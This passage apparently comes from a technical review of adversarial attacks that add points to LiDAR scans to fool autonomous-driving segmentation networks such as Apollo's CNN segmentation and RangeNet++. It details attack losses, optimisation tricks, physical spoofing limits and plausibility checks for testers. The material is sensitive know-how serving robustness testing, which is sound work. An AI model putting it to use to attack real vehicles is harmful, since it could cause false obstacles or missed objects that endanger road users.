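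Adv-LiDAR attacked the network in the step that Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* calls "CNN (convolutional neural network) Segmentation". The network separates cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians from the rest of the scan, but has no classes for road or vegetation. It makes predictions for grid cells instead of individual points. Adv-LiDAR is therefore evidence about segmenting obstacles, a narrower task than labelling a whole street.

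The grid has 512 by 512 cells and extends 60 metres from the sensor in each direction, so each cell is about 23 centimetres wide. Preprocessing describes each cell by eight numbers:

- the number of points, their mean height and their mean intensity
- the height of the highest point and that point's intensity
- the direction and distance of the cell's centre from the sensor
- whether the cell contains any points

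Apollo can also use a road map to filter out points that lie off the road. Cao and colleagues say the cell statistics are computed from the filtered points, but in the version that Apollo documents, a setting that computes them from the entire scan is on by default. This setting determines whether points added beside the road can affect the network, so anyone repeating the test would need to check it.

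For each cell, the network predicts a class, an object height and an offset to the centre of the object the cell belongs to. It also gives two scores between 0 and 1. Objectness is the probability that the cell belongs to an object, and positiveness is the confidence in the detection.

The software then links each cell to the one its offset points to, and groups the linked cells into candidate obstacles. It drops cells with objectness below 0.5 and collects the points in the remaining cells, leaving out any more than half a metre above the object's predicted height. Finally, it discards any group that has an average positiveness below 0.1 or fewer than three points.

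Because the software groups points by cell, an attack can change how it classifies original points without moving them. If added points make the network classify a cell as part of a vehicle, the ground points in that cell become part of the vehicle too. In one successful attack by Cao and colleagues, 20 added points produced an obstacle containing 283 points, so at least 263 of them were original. Cao and colleagues found that such obstacles include reflections from the ground.

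### How Adv-LiDAR merges and moves the points

Let X be the original scan, T′ the added points and Φ the preprocessing that turns points into cell statistics. The attack minimises

L(Φ(X) ⊕ Φ(T′)), with T′ ∈ A

where A is the set of point patterns that the attacker can produce and ⊕ merges the two sets of statistics. Ordinary addition would be wrong here, since the mean height of a merged cell is not the sum of the two means. For a cell with n₁ original points of mean height h₁ and n₂ added points of mean height h₂, the merged values are

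count = n₁ + n₂

mean height = (n₁h₁ + n₂h₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The mean intensity follows the same weighted formula. The maximum height is the larger of the two sets' maxima, and the intensity of the highest point comes from whichever set contains that point. The cell's direction and distance stay the same.

Take a cell with four original points near the ground, to which an attacker adds two higher ones:

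| Statistic | Four original points | Two added points | Merged cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean height | 0.2 m | 1.5 m | 0.63 m |
| Maximum height | 0.3 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
| Mean intensity | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Intensity of the highest point | 25 | 60 | 60 |

The mean height is (4 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.5) / 6, or 0.63 metres. With 40 ground points in the cell, the same two added points would raise the mean only to 0.26 metres, but the maximum would still be 1.6 metres. A single high point sets both the maximum height and the intensity that goes with it, however many points lie below.

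The grid also loses information about how the points are arranged. Two high points above a patch of road can give statistics similar to those of a sloping surface. Cao and colleagues say this loss of height information is why ground points get mixed into false obstacles. They suggest filtering out ground reflections before converting the points to a flat grid, and either adding more features to each cell or avoiding the conversion.

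Adv-LiDAR starts with a pattern of points recorded in a laser experiment and adjusts only three numbers, which set the whole pattern's rotation around the sensor, its distance from the sensor, and the scale of its heights. The recorded intensities stay the same. Optimising three numbers instead of the 180 coordinates of sixty freely moving points makes the search much smaller, but it also rules out many patterns that might work better.

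Moving the pattern across the grid would normally make the cell statistics jump as points passed from one cell to the next. Cao and colleagues avoid these jumps with bilinear interpolation, which blends the statistics of the four nearest cells. If the pattern moves a quarter of a cell sideways, each blended value is three quarters from one cell and a quarter from the next. The blend changes smoothly, which gives the attack a useful gradient. The method then applies the chosen movement to the 3D points and appends them to the scan. Each real point falls in only one cell, so an attack that works on blended cells may fail on real ones. A tester who uses a similar shortcut should score the final points with the ordinary preprocessing.

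The loss combines the two scores that determine whether a cell ends up in an obstacle:

L = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) × G

The sum runs over all cells, and G is a bell-shaped weight centred on where the attacker wants the obstacle to appear. Raising either score near that location lowers the loss.

The loss only approximates the rules that Apollo applies afterwards. A cell with objectness 0.45 and positiveness 0.9 contributes 0.595 before weighting, while one with objectness 0.55 and positiveness 0.2 contributes 0.89. The first is better under the loss, which the optimiser minimises, but Apollo drops it because its objectness is below 0.5. The attacker's aim is an obstacle in the final output, so the success rate has to be measured there instead of inferred from the loss.

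### Blind insertion against optimised points

Before building Adv-LiDAR, Cao and colleagues tried inserting points without using the network at all. They ran three experiments:

1. They added patterns recorded in an earlier laser experiment by other researchers, and patterns from their own improved version of it.
2. They placed their own recorded patterns at 100 angles spread evenly around the car.
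3. They generated 100 random patterns, each with 160 points at distances of 4 to 6 metres, arranged in 16 rows of 10.

None of the hundred attempts produced an obstacle. This result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, but it shows that simply adding points in front of the car rarely works. Cao and colleagues suggest that the patterns were too narrow and had too few points to resemble a vehicle, which can return as many as a thousand points.

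The Adv-LiDAR experiments used budgets of 20, 40 and 60 points; 60 was the most the researchers could reliably produce with their equipment. They tested the attack on 300 scans from a 30-second recording made with a 64-beam Velodyne sensor on local roads in Sunnyvale, California. They counted an attack as successful if Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car.

Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, often got stuck when used on its own. The loss had many small bumps but was nearly flat over longer distances, so small steps became trapped in the bumps and larger ones followed gradients that pointed the wrong way. Cao and colleagues therefore sampled n rotations and n distances around the target position, ran the optimiser from all n² combinations, and kept the best result. This is practical because so few numbers describe the pattern's movement.

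With sampling and 60 points, the success rate was around 75%. Averaged over the three budgets, it was 43.3% with sampling and 18.9% with plain optimisation. These averages are the fairer measure of what sampling contributes, because the 75% applies only to the largest budget. The 18.9% comes from the paper's results section, but its introduction gives the average for plain optimisation as 30%.

The attack usually worked with 60 optimised points but never with 160 random ones, so the network would have passed a robustness test that only adds random points. But the 300 scans are close to every scan the sensor recorded in a 30-second drive, and neighbouring scans show almost the same scene. The result is therefore better evidence of how often the attack works along one stretch of road than of how well it would work elsewhere.

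The successful patterns usually worked on other scans too. Cao and colleagues added each 60-point pattern that had worked to the next 15 scans, which cover about 1.5 seconds, and it still worked more than 75% of the time on average. They also applied the successful movement to five newly recorded versions of the laser pattern, and between 82% and 90% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the budget. Both tests began with attacks that had already succeeded, so these percentages do not apply to all 300 scans.

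Apollo classified every false obstacle as a vehicle, although the loss did not specify a class. In a simulation based on recorded driving data, one false vehicle made the planned speed drop from 43 km/h to zero within a second. In another, a false vehicle kept the car waiting after the traffic light had turned green. The simulator had no physics engine, and the simulated car followed Apollo's plan exactly, so these runs show the effect on the software's decisions, not on a moving car.

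Changing a network's input format might not remove its weakness to added points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports that detectors based on bird's-eye, voxel and point inputs all ignore occlusion patterns. A real car blocks the sensor's view of the road behind it, but appending points to a file does not remove the road points behind them, and none of these detectors uses that difference. This result is for detectors, so segmentation networks would need their own test.

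### Range images and the one-pixel limit

In a range image, each pixel holds one distance. Zhou, Lei and colleagues, in *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++*, explain how RangeNet++, a widely used segmentation network, assigns points to pixels. For an image of width W and height H, a point (x, y, z) at distance r goes to

column = ½ [1 − arctan(y, x) / π] · W

row = [1 − (arcsin(z / r) + f_down) / f] · H

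where f is the sensor's vertical field of view and f_down the part of it below the horizontal. If several points land on the same pixel, RangeNet++ keeps the nearest.

An added point that lands on an empty pixel gives that pixel a value. On an occupied pixel, it replaces the existing point if it is nearer to the sensor and is discarded if it is farther away.

An added point can easily disappear from the network's input. The copy whose three optimisation steps appeared earlier started at the original point's position, (12.00, 3.00, 0.50) metres, and ended at (12.05, 2.98, 0.48). In an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels with a field of view of 28°, of which 25° lie below the horizontal, the original point falls at column 472.1 and row 1.6, and the copy at column 472.5 and row 1.8. Both belong to the pixel in column 472 and row 1. The original is 12.38 metres from the sensor and the copy 12.42 metres,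 so RangeNet++ discards the copy and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

If the copy had moved 4 centimetres nearer instead, it would have replaced the original point, and the range stored in one pixel would have dropped by 4 centimetres. The network would have received the same input if the original point had been moved. Duplicating points and shifting them slightly, as Mahima and colleagues did, is therefore a poor test of adding points to a range image. Their study included no range-image networks.

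Even without an attack, more than a third of the points in an average SemanticKITTI scan cannot have their own pixel, because the scan has about 104,000 points and the 64 by 1,024 image has only 65,536 pixels. The sensor takes about 2,000 horizontal steps per turn, so two neighbouring measurements from the same beam typically share a pixel. A point added on an empty ray may therefore still fall in the same pixel as a point from the ray beside it.

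An added point has much effect only if it lands in an empty pixel or well in front of the existing surface. If a pixel shows a wall at 30 metres and the attacker adds a point at 12 metres, the distance in that pixel drops by 18 metres, and the convolutions carry this change to the surrounding pixels. Points in neighbouring pixels may be far apart in space, so the added point can affect the labels of the wall 18 metres behind it more easily than those of a nearby object in another part of the image.

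RangeNet++ stores distance, three coordinates and intensity in each pixel. All five values have to change together when an added point takes over a pixel. If an attack changes the distance but not the coordinates, the network receives a combination that no single point could produce. A tester can avoid this by adding the points in 3D and then running the normal projection.

### Attacks that change existing pixels

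Most available attacks on range images make small changes to many pixels, whereas added points make large changes to a few. Adding 1,000 points can alter at most 1.5% of the pixels in a 64-by-1,024 image.

*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* compares changes made in 3D with changes made directly to the range image. It tests LENet, a compact range-image network. The network's score without an attack matches the one the paper reports for SemanticPOSS, a university campus dataset. The image attack uses projected gradient descent to raise the segmentation loss and changes each pixel's distance value by at most ε.

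| Input to the network | IoU |
|---|---|
| Clean scan | 0.527 |
| Attack in 3D, followed by projection | 0.444 |
| Attack on the range image | 0.365 |

The image attack lowered the score by 0.162, almost twice the 3D attack's 0.083. The paper attributes this to projection rounding away part of a change made in 3D, which is consistent with the disappearing copy above. A change to the image avoids that loss because it is made after projection.

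The size of this gap depends on the limits set on each attack. An attack limited to changing the distance in a pixel can move a point only along its line of sight, while one limited by movement in 3D can also shift it sideways, though the projection discards many of these shifts. The two limits can't be converted exactly, so the factor of two is specific to this pair of attacks. Neither result measures the effect of adding points, because the image attack changes existing distances and the paper's 3D comparison concerns perturbations. The study is mainly about a purification defence, which tries to clean the image before segmentation.

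A larger ε lowered the score more. On SemanticPOSS, the score fell to 0.398, 0.365 and 0.344 at ε values of 3, 6 and 9. On SemanticKITTI, it fell from 0.647 to 0.501, 0.469 and 0.417 at the same values.

Zhou and colleagues changed range images without using gradients. For every pixel, they took the average difference from its eight neighbours, multiplied it by a number between 0 and 1, and added the result to the pixel. This makes neighbouring pixels more alike and blurs the edges of objects. When this number was chosen at random for each image, RangeNet++ dropped from 40.7% to 27.0% mean IoU, and its score for cars fell from 80.2% to 60.1%. Blurring the edges between objects can evidently reduce a network's accuracy a lot. Added points would tend to create new edges instead, so the result gives little idea of how they would affect RangeNet++.

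The diffusion attack by Bouras and colleagues generates an entirely new range image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic image remains. The model in this attack also receives a label map from SemanticKITTI, which specifies where the road, cars and other classes belong. During the second half of the 50 steps, the attack slightly changes the unfinished image in the direction that raises the loss of a segmentation network called CENet. For comparison, Bouras and colleagues generate a clean image from the same noise and label map without these changes.

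The test covered 1,024 images at three attack strengths. At the middle strength, mean IoU fell by 46.8% for CENet and by 40.1% for RangeNet++, which was not used to create the images. At the highest strength, the drops were 64.2% and 58.4%, but the images also became less like real scans, according to a measure that compares the statistics of the two.

These percentages are relative to very low starting scores. On the clean generated images, mean IoU was 9.19% for CENet and 18.91% for RangeNet++. CENet's 46.8% drop was therefore a fall from 9.19% to about 4.9%. Both networks had learned from real scans and already labelled most classes badly in the generated ones. The damage is easier to interpret for classes that started higher. At the middle strength, CENet's IoU fell from 42.1% to 5.8% for cars and from 65.7% to 48.2% for road.

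The attack shows that a network can fail on smooth, realistic-looking range images as well as noisy ones. But it does not start from a recorded scan, so there are no original points whose labels a tester could compare before and after. It also cannot show what an attacker could achieve by adding points to a real scene.

Testing software has the same gap. *LiDAR-SHIELD* can add points when attacking a detector, but its attacks on segmentation networks only modify the range image. To test point-adding on a range-image network, a tester would have to choose a set of pixels and a distance for each, then accept a change only where the pixel is empty or the new point is nearer than the old one. The budget would limit the number of pixels changed but would not restrict each distance to a small change. The tester should also report how many original points the new ones replaced, because the drop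 in mean IoU reflects both the added points and the lost ones.

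## Checking that a real sensor could have recorded the added points

A sensor normally records one return per ray, much as RangeNet++ keeps one point per pixel. An attack that writes extra points into the file can break this limit and others set by the sensor's design and the scene. A tester can check the added points for beam angle, one return per ray, occlusion, loss of the points behind them, intensity, horizontal width, ground contact and consistency between scans. The beam angle check comes first because it moves points, and a point's final ray determines which existing return it competes with.

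### Moving each point onto a ray

An added point that lies between two beams has to move onto one of them. Velodyne's VLP-16, the sensor in many spoofing experiments, has 16 beams. Cao and colleagues give the beams' vertical angles as −15° to 15° in steps of 2°.

Suppose an attack places a point 10 metres from a VLP-16 and 0.30 metres above the sensor's height. Its vertical angle is arcsin(0.30 / 10), or 1.7°. The nearest beam is at 1°, so the tester moves the point to that beam without changing its distance from the sensor. The point is then 10 · sin 1°, or 0.17 metres, above the sensor's height.

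The point has dropped 13 centimetres, more than twice the 5-centimetre limit on movement used in some digital attacks. Vertically, neighbouring beams are 35 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 1.75 metres apart at 50 metres, and a point may have to move by up to half that gap. The horizontal correction is much smaller, because rays 0.2° apart are separated by 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres.

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun and colleagues move every added point to its nearest ray in this way. For the ATLAS benchmark, Zhang and colleagues convert each point to a distance and two angles. They assign the vertical angle to the nearest of 64 beams and the horizontal angle to one of about 2,651 bins, each 0.1358° wide. This gives a grid of about 170,000 rays that can each be checked separately.

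The added points' vertical angles have to match those of the sensor that recorded the dataset. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, describe the HDL-64E, the model used for SemanticKITTI. Its beams run from −24.8° to 2°, with 32 lasers spaced a third of a degree apart in the upper block and 32 spaced half a degree apart in the lower one. Seven of the VLP-16's beams point higher than 2°, so if a tester pastes a spoofing pattern from a VLP-16 into a SemanticKITTI scan, the points from those beams lie at angles the HDL-64E doesn't cover.

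Running the checks on the clean scan is also useful, because genuine points can fail them too. Rotation speed drifts slightly, so two genuine points can fall into the same grid cell. If 2% of the genuine points fail a check, a 2% failure rate among the added points is not evidence that a real sensor couldn't have recorded them.

Moving points onto rays after the optimisation can undo the attack, so the tester has to score the network on the corrected scan. Alternatively, the attack can keep the points on rays throughout. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, starts from random points near the target, fixes both angles of each point and uses the gradient to change only its distance. The optimiser then adjusts one coordinate per point instead of three, but it can't move a point to a different ray, so the result depends on the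 starting rays. The later fusion study by Yang and colleagues therefore allows several random restarts.

Attacks that keep points on their rays can still work, at least against object detectors. The first of these attacks hid 84% of cars from PointPillars and 51% from SECOND with fewer than 100 points above each car. The fusion study attacked a detector that combines LiDAR with camera images, and hid 39% of cars with 20 points and 99% with 200.

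### Which return the sensor keeps

Once every added point is on a ray, the tester has to compare it with whatever the sensor already recorded there. ATLAS does this with three visibility rules:

1. If the added point lies behind every return from the scene, discard it.
2. If it is nearer than every return from the scene, keep it and delete the returns behind it.
3. If it lies between two returns, keep it together with the nearer one and delete everything farther away.

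For the point at 10 metres on the 1° beam, the outcome depends on what else is on the ray:

| Existing returns on the ray | Returns after the check |
|---|---|
| None | 10 m |
| 8 m | 8 m |
| 25 m | 10 m |
| 8 m and 25 m | 8 m and 10 m |

The case in the last row can occur only in data with more than one return per ray. The rules compare added points with the scene, but two added points can also land on the same ray. The tester can then keep only one.

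The rules follow from the way light travels. A surface at 8 metres stops the pulse before it gets to 10 metres, and a surface at 10 metres stops it before it gets to 25. An added point that represents a solid surface therefore has to remove the original point behind it. If H is the set of original points hidden in this way, the network should receive

P′ = (P \ H) ∪ Z

instead of P ∪ Z, where P \ H means the original scan without the hidden points.

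ATLAS makes one exception to the second rule. With a probability of 0.01, it keeps the nearest return behind the added point, because a sensor sometimes records two echoes from one pulse. If an attack puts 1,000 points in front of existing returns, about ten of those returns remain. For a dataset with one return per ray, the tester should set this probability to zero.

Hidden points complicate the scoring because a target point in H no longer has a label to compare. Both studies by Yang and colleagues avoid this by adding points only above the car's roof, where they do not block the car's own points. A segmentation tester could do the same, preferably on rays that go into empty sky. The two studies allow one added point per ray, but their published algorithms append the points to the scan and have no step that deletes background points, such as those from a wall or tree, already recorded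 on the same ray.

The ATLAS rules fit solid objects better than they fit spoofing. A false signal comes from the attacker's equipment, so its apparent position can be behind a real surface. In strongest-return mode, the usual setting in vehicles, the sensor keeps the strongest echo even if it is not the first. A strong false signal that arrives late could replace the real return at 8 metres with a false one at 10. ATLAS discards such points, so its simulated attacker is somewhat weaker than the sensor's logic would allow. A tester can check whether this matters for a given network by running the attack twice, once keeping the nearest return and once always keeping the added point.

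### Intensity

In strongest-return mode, intensity helps determine which return the sensor keeps, so the tester has to check intensity too. A duplicate that stays on the same surface as its source point can reasonably copy that point's intensity. A point added in open space has no source point, so the tester has to get its intensity from somewhere else.

Zhang and colleagues take whole vehicles from Waymo's recordings, along with their intensities, and adjust those intensities for the new distance. They do the same for elongation, a measure of how far an echo has spread in time, which Waymo stores for every point. Cao and colleagues found that a spoofed signal was strongest and steadiest near the centre of the affected area, so a realistic spoofed patch should fade towards its edges.

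An optimiser that sets intensity freely might make a point in mid-air as bright as a road sign. A tester can check how much an attack depends on such values by replacing them with intensities from real points at a similar distance and running the network again.

### Horizontal width

Roadside spoofing equipment reaches the sensor from one direction and affects a limited sector around that direction. Cao and colleagues measured a sector of 8°, and both studies by Yang and colleagues assume less than 10°. The limit is strictest close to the car, because an 8° sector is 0.84 metres wide at 6 metres and 5.6 metres wide at 40 metres. Sun and colleagues say that a real car close in front takes up about 15°, so a spoofed pattern within the limit could imitate only part of it.

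To check the width, the tester finds the smallest sector that contains all the added points. The calculation has to account for angles wrapping around behind the sensor, where 179° and −179° are 2° apart. An attack that duplicates the most salient points of a whole scan will usually fail this check, because those points can lie in any direction from the sensor.

More recent work relaxes this limit. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced nearly all the points within 80°, and uses that width in its own simulations. A test report therefore needs to state the width the test allowed and the experiment that justifies it.

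### Ground contact

The occlusion check already catches many points below the road. If the sensor is 1.8 metres above a flat road, its −5° beam meets the surface at 1.8 / sin 5°, or 20.7 metres. An added point 25 metres along that beam would be 38 centimetres underground, and the first visibility rule discards it because the road return is nearer. But if the road was too dark or wet to send back an echo, the ray is empty and the point passes. The tester then has to estimate the ground's height from nearby points.

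A sensor could record a spoofed cluster of points floating above the road, but not a parked car floating there. Zhang and colleagues therefore align their phantom vehicles with the ground. An optimiser does not keep added points at ground level unless the tester constrains it to. Sun and colleagues noticed that Adv-LiDAR, the attack on Apollo's bird's-eye grid, tended to lift its patterns slightly.

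A sensor can also record a pattern whose shape no object in the scene could cause. Sun and colleagues took 38 points from a car that was mostly hidden behind another vehicle and moved them to an open position 6 metres ahead, where they covered 4.9°. All three of their detectors reported a car. Spoofing equipment could produce this pattern, but a real car could not, because nothing in the new position would have hidden part of it, and a fully visible car at that distance returns about 2,000 points. A report should therefore say whether "plausible" means that the sensor could record the points or that an object in the scene could cause them.

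### Consistency between scans

Software that combines several scans might detect a pattern that changes position abruptly from one scan to the next, but a network that labels each scan separately cannot. Zhang and colleagues keep each phantom vehicle in place for 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds. It stays at the same position relative to the moving car in one version of the benchmark, and at a fixed place on the road as the car approaches in the other.

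The tester has to check the fixed version again in every scan. If the car drives at 10 metres per second and the phantom is 20 metres ahead in the last scan, it was 51 metres ahead in the first. At 50 metres, a pattern made for 20 metres has two fifths of its original angular width and height, so it covers about a sixth as many rays. Many of its points then share a ray, so the tester has to remove the surplus. Pasting the same coordinates into every scan would also ignore the small shifts in the ray grid from one turn to the next.

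Real spoofed points also don't all appear in every scan. Cao and colleagues could produce about 100 points, but only about 60 of them reliably, so a simulation that includes all 100 in every scan overstates what their equipment did.

Other software in the car may limit how fast a pattern can move. Nagata and colleagues attacked SLAM, software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive scans. Such software ignores a match if the two points are too far apart, so the false points must stay within that distance from one scan to the next:

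(d_max − d_min) · Δt / t_cycle ≤ M

Here d_max and d_min are the farthest and nearest distances of the false points, t_cycle is the time they take to move between the two, Δt is the time between scans, and M is the largest distance at which the software still accepts a match. In the simulations, a false wall moved between 1 and 50 metres in 5 seconds, or 0.98 metres per scan at ten scans per second. The limit M comes from the matching software, not the sensor, so it does not apply to a test of single-scan segmentation.

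### Why a small Chamfer distance proves little

Many papers on digital attacks cite a small Chamfer distance as evidence that the changes are subtle. But a sensor often could not have recorded both an original point and an added point very close to it.

Take an original point on a wall, 10 metres from a VLP-16 and on its 1° beam, with rays 0.2° apart horizontally. An attack duplicates the point and shifts the copy slightly:

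| Shift of the copy | Change in angle | Ray after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm towards the sensor | none | the original point's ray |
| 5 cm upwards | 0.29° | the original point's ray |
| 3 cm sideways | 0.17° | the next ray, where the wall already has a return |

In all three cases, the copy lies on a ray that already has a genuine point. The sensor could normally record only one of them. As in a range image, the copy either disappears or replaces the genuine point, so the scan gains no point.

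The Chamfer distance does not measure any of this. Adding 1,000 such copies, each 3 centimetres from its source, to a scan of 120,000 points gives a distance of 0.25 millimetres, using the unsquared formula from earlier. Adding a cluster of 60 points in open space, 5 metres from the nearest surface, gives about 2.5 millimetres. The cluster's distance is ten times larger, although the cluster could pass every check above.

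Mahima and colleagues, whose segmentation attack shifts duplicates in this way, use Chamfer distance to measure imperceptibility. They say their iterative attacks are not physically realisable, but their scores are still useful for comparing how sensitive networks are to edited data. To learn what an attacker outside the car could do, a tester would have to correct the same scans and count how many of the added points remain.

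### Whether the points have to fool people

These studies adopted the Chamfer distance along with an assumption from research on images, where attackers try to make changes too small for a person to notice. Sun and colleagues reject that assumption for LiDAR. They argue that people do not look at point clouds while a car is driving, so stealth is not the attacker's main concern. The attacker is limited by how many false points the equipment can produce and where it can put them.

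Lee, Bae and colleagues take the opposite view in *A Realistic Multi-Modal Attack for LiDAR Systems*, a poster presented in December 2025. They criticise existing attacks for producing point clouds that people easily recognise as false, and propose a method meant to deceive both the network and a human inspector. The method respects the sensor's vertical resolution and range, and uses labels from a camera image to add points only where an object could plausibly be. The poster reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that the method deceives either.

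Sun and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to test a segmentation network. The network labels the scan within a fraction of a second, without anyone examining it first. If the tester also requires the points to look natural to people, the test leaves out attacks that would work on the road. For example, an oddly shaped cluster in mid-air may look absurd to a person but still change the labels of the road below it.

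The other aim makes sense when people examine the data, for example after an accident or when they label scans for training. But neither a Chamfer distance nor a set of sensor rules can show that people would miss an attack. To find out, a tester would have to give people clean and altered scans and measure how often they can tell which is which.

### How many points attackers have produced

If the equipment's capability is the right limit, testers need to know what it is. The reported number of false points has grown quickly. According to Cao and colleagues, Shin and colleagues had earlier produced at most 10, all in one horizontal line. In 2019, Cao and colleagues' own setup covered all 16 beams of a VLP-16 and produced about 100 points, 60 of them reliably. A year later, Sun and colleagues reached a stable maximum of 200 points within 10°, also on a VLP-16.

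The next increase was much larger. Zhang and colleagues credit *PLA-LiDAR*, a study of laser attacks on object detectors, with adding up to 4,200 points, but do not name the sensor. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) reports adding more than 6,000 points in a chosen pattern, such as the shape of a person. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), Jin, Jiang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference instead of laser light and produced more than 16,000 points on a VLP-16. They report that the best laser attack on that sensor produced fewer than 3,000 points at the same rotation speed.

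Rotation speed determines how many rays the sensor fires per turn. The VLP-16's horizontal spacing ranges from 0.1° to 0.4°, depending on that speed. At 0.4° it fires 14,400 rays per turn, so with one return per ray it could not record 16,000 points in a turn. At 0.2° it fires 28,800. The table compares some of the added-point counts with 28,800 and with an average KITTI scan of 120,000 points.

| False points | Share of the VLP-16's rays at 0.2° | Relative to a KITTI scan |
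|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 0.17% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 16,000 | 56% | 13% |

A budget taken from a VLP-16 experiment can therefore grow about fourfold when a tester converts it to a percentage and applies that percentage to a KITTI scan. Cao and colleagues give a reason not to scale it this way. They expected their equipment to reach no more beams on a 64-beam sensor than on a 16-beam one, because both take about the same time to fire through all their vertical angles. They thought the same kind of attack would work on the HDL-64E because its design is similar, but they took their measurements on the VLP-16.

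The counts also give little information about how precisely points can be placed. Sun and colleagues could place points only to within about 10 centimetres, and they built two finely controlled patterns, with 140 and 47 points. Zhang and colleagues cite 140 points as that study's result, although the study states a maximum of 200. To test whether errors of this size mattered, Sun and colleagues randomly rescaled the coordinates of their digital patterns. With an average displacement of about 10 centimetres, the attacks still succeeded about 70% of the time. A segmentation attack would be much harder to carry out if it needed every point within a centimetre of its optimised position, and a tester can check for this by adding similar random errors.

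In 2020, Sun and colleagues wrote that if an attacker could spoof around 1,500 points distributed like those of a real car, no model could tell the difference. Later work has reported spoofing far more points than that, but this does not mean an attacker can arrange them accurately enough to match a real car.

### Older and newer sensors

All the counts above for a named sensor come from the VLP-16, which Guesmi and Shafique class as a first-generation model from 2016. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to send a false echo at the right moment. Guesmi and Shafique's table lists this feature for five of six new-generation sensors and for none of the three first-generation ones.

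The difference affects which attacks work. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* introduces a new way of removing objects because the latest existing method was of limited use against new-generation sensors. It also describes many of its 15 findings as direct challenges to earlier beliefs about spoofing. A maximum from a VLP-16 is therefore a poor guide to a sensor with random timing, whether the attack adds points or removes them.

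The word "generation" is too vague for a test report. Guesmi and Shafique describe Velodyne's VLS-128 as one of the newer sensors in their text but list it as first-generation in their table. A report should name the sensor model and state whether the sensor randomises its timing.

### Digital budgets against physical ones

Some digital attacks add a number of points within the range of these experiments. Adv-LiDAR's 60 points and the 2022 detector study's 164 per KITTI scan are both below the maximum of 200 that Sun and colleagues reported. ATLAS uses 100 to 1,000 points.

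Mahima and colleagues give the largest budget in their segmentation study as an injection ratio of 0.09, but they never state the unit. In a scan of 120,000 points, that would be 10,800 added points if 0.09 is a fraction, or 108 if it is a percentage.

A ratio of 0.09 in the paper very probably means 9%, not 0.09%. The paper uses percent signs inconsistently. The text gives one limit on movement as 0.1%, while a table lists what appears to be the same setting as 0.1, with identical scores for five of the six networks. The removal attack uses the same ratios and provides better evidence. Mahima and colleagues counted every point it removed as an error. They found that PointNet++ still labelled the remaining points almost as well as before, so nearly all of the drop in its score came from the removed points. At a ratio of 0.09, its mean IoU fell by 27%. Removing 0.09% of the points, or 108,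 could have caused this only if almost all of them belonged to a few rare classes. Removing 9%, or 10,800, explains the drop much more easily.

That is 54 times the maximum Sun and colleagues reported, and more than any of the laser attacks above produced. The added points would also fail the width check with any equipment. A 10° sector of an HDL-64E scan contains only about 3,600 rays, so at one return per ray, 10,800 points would fill a sector of about 30° and replace every genuine return in it. An 80° sector would have room for them, but Mahima and colleagues' attack places its points wherever the saliency is highest, which can be anywhere around the car.

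An attacker may therefore be unable to produce even a small number of added points because of where they are. The detector study's 164 points are few enough for the equipment of 2020, but they start from the most salient places in the whole scan, and an attacker with a single device could reach only those within its sector. For a comparable segmentation test, the tester could allow 200 points on separate rays within one 10° sector, try that sector in several directions around the car, and report the worst result.

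## Added points that come from real objects

Points from a solid object near the road satisfy the ray and occlusion rules automatically, because a real sensor records them. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of physically realisable attacks on LiDAR segmentation to include real-world tests. They stood pieces of cardboard near a parked car, drove a LiDAR towards it, and found that PointNet labelled almost all of the car's points as ground.

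### Optimising locations instead of shapes

Earlier attacks with objects optimised the object's shape. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) deformed a virtual object on a car's roof until detectors missed the car. They calculated where the sensor's rays would hit the object and added those points to KITTI scans. The best shapes hid about 80% of cars from PIXOR, a detector that uses a bird's-eye view of the scene, while random objects had little effect. A real object would have to be manufactured accurately, and the sensor would still sample only a few points on its surface.

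Zhu and colleagues allow any object that reflects laser light and optimise only its location. They represent each object as a random cluster of at most 10 points, no more than 30 centimetres across, and generate a new cluster at every iteration of the search. A location therefore scores well only if it works with many different clusters. Five clusters contain at most 50 points, or about 0.05% of an average SemanticKITTI scan.

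The attacker drives through the scene with a similar sensor and records scans from the positions the victim's car might pass through. They then search for one set of locations that works in all these scans. They measure the locations from a fixed object, such as the parked car, because the sensor's coordinates move with the vehicle.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues' companion study on detection, *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, compares the two approaches. In its tests on KITTI scans, moving the added objects 15 centimetres from their intended positions reduced the success rate of Tu and colleagues' method from 77% to 43%, but that of the location-based method only from 82% to 78%.

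The limit of 10 points suits distant objects better than near ones. The Ouster OS1-64 sensor that Zhu and colleagues used on the road has 64 beams over 45°, or about one every 0.7° if they are evenly spaced. At 20 metres the beams are 25 centimetres apart, so only one or two hit a 30-centimetre board. At 5 metres about five hit it, and each probably records several points, so the board returns more points than the simulated cluster could contain.

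### Why the loss counts mislabelled points

An attacker can try to make a network label a parked car as ground, or the road ahead as vegetation, by maximising the sum of its scores for the desired label over all the target points. This sum can be high even when several points keep their correct labels, because one point with a very high score can outweigh them.

Take three points on a car, each with a score of 5 for "vehicle". The network gives a point whichever label has the higher score. The table compares three possible layouts of the added objects:

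| Layout | "Ground" scores of the three points | Sum | Points labelled ground | Zhu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 4, 4 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 16.5 | 3 | 0 |
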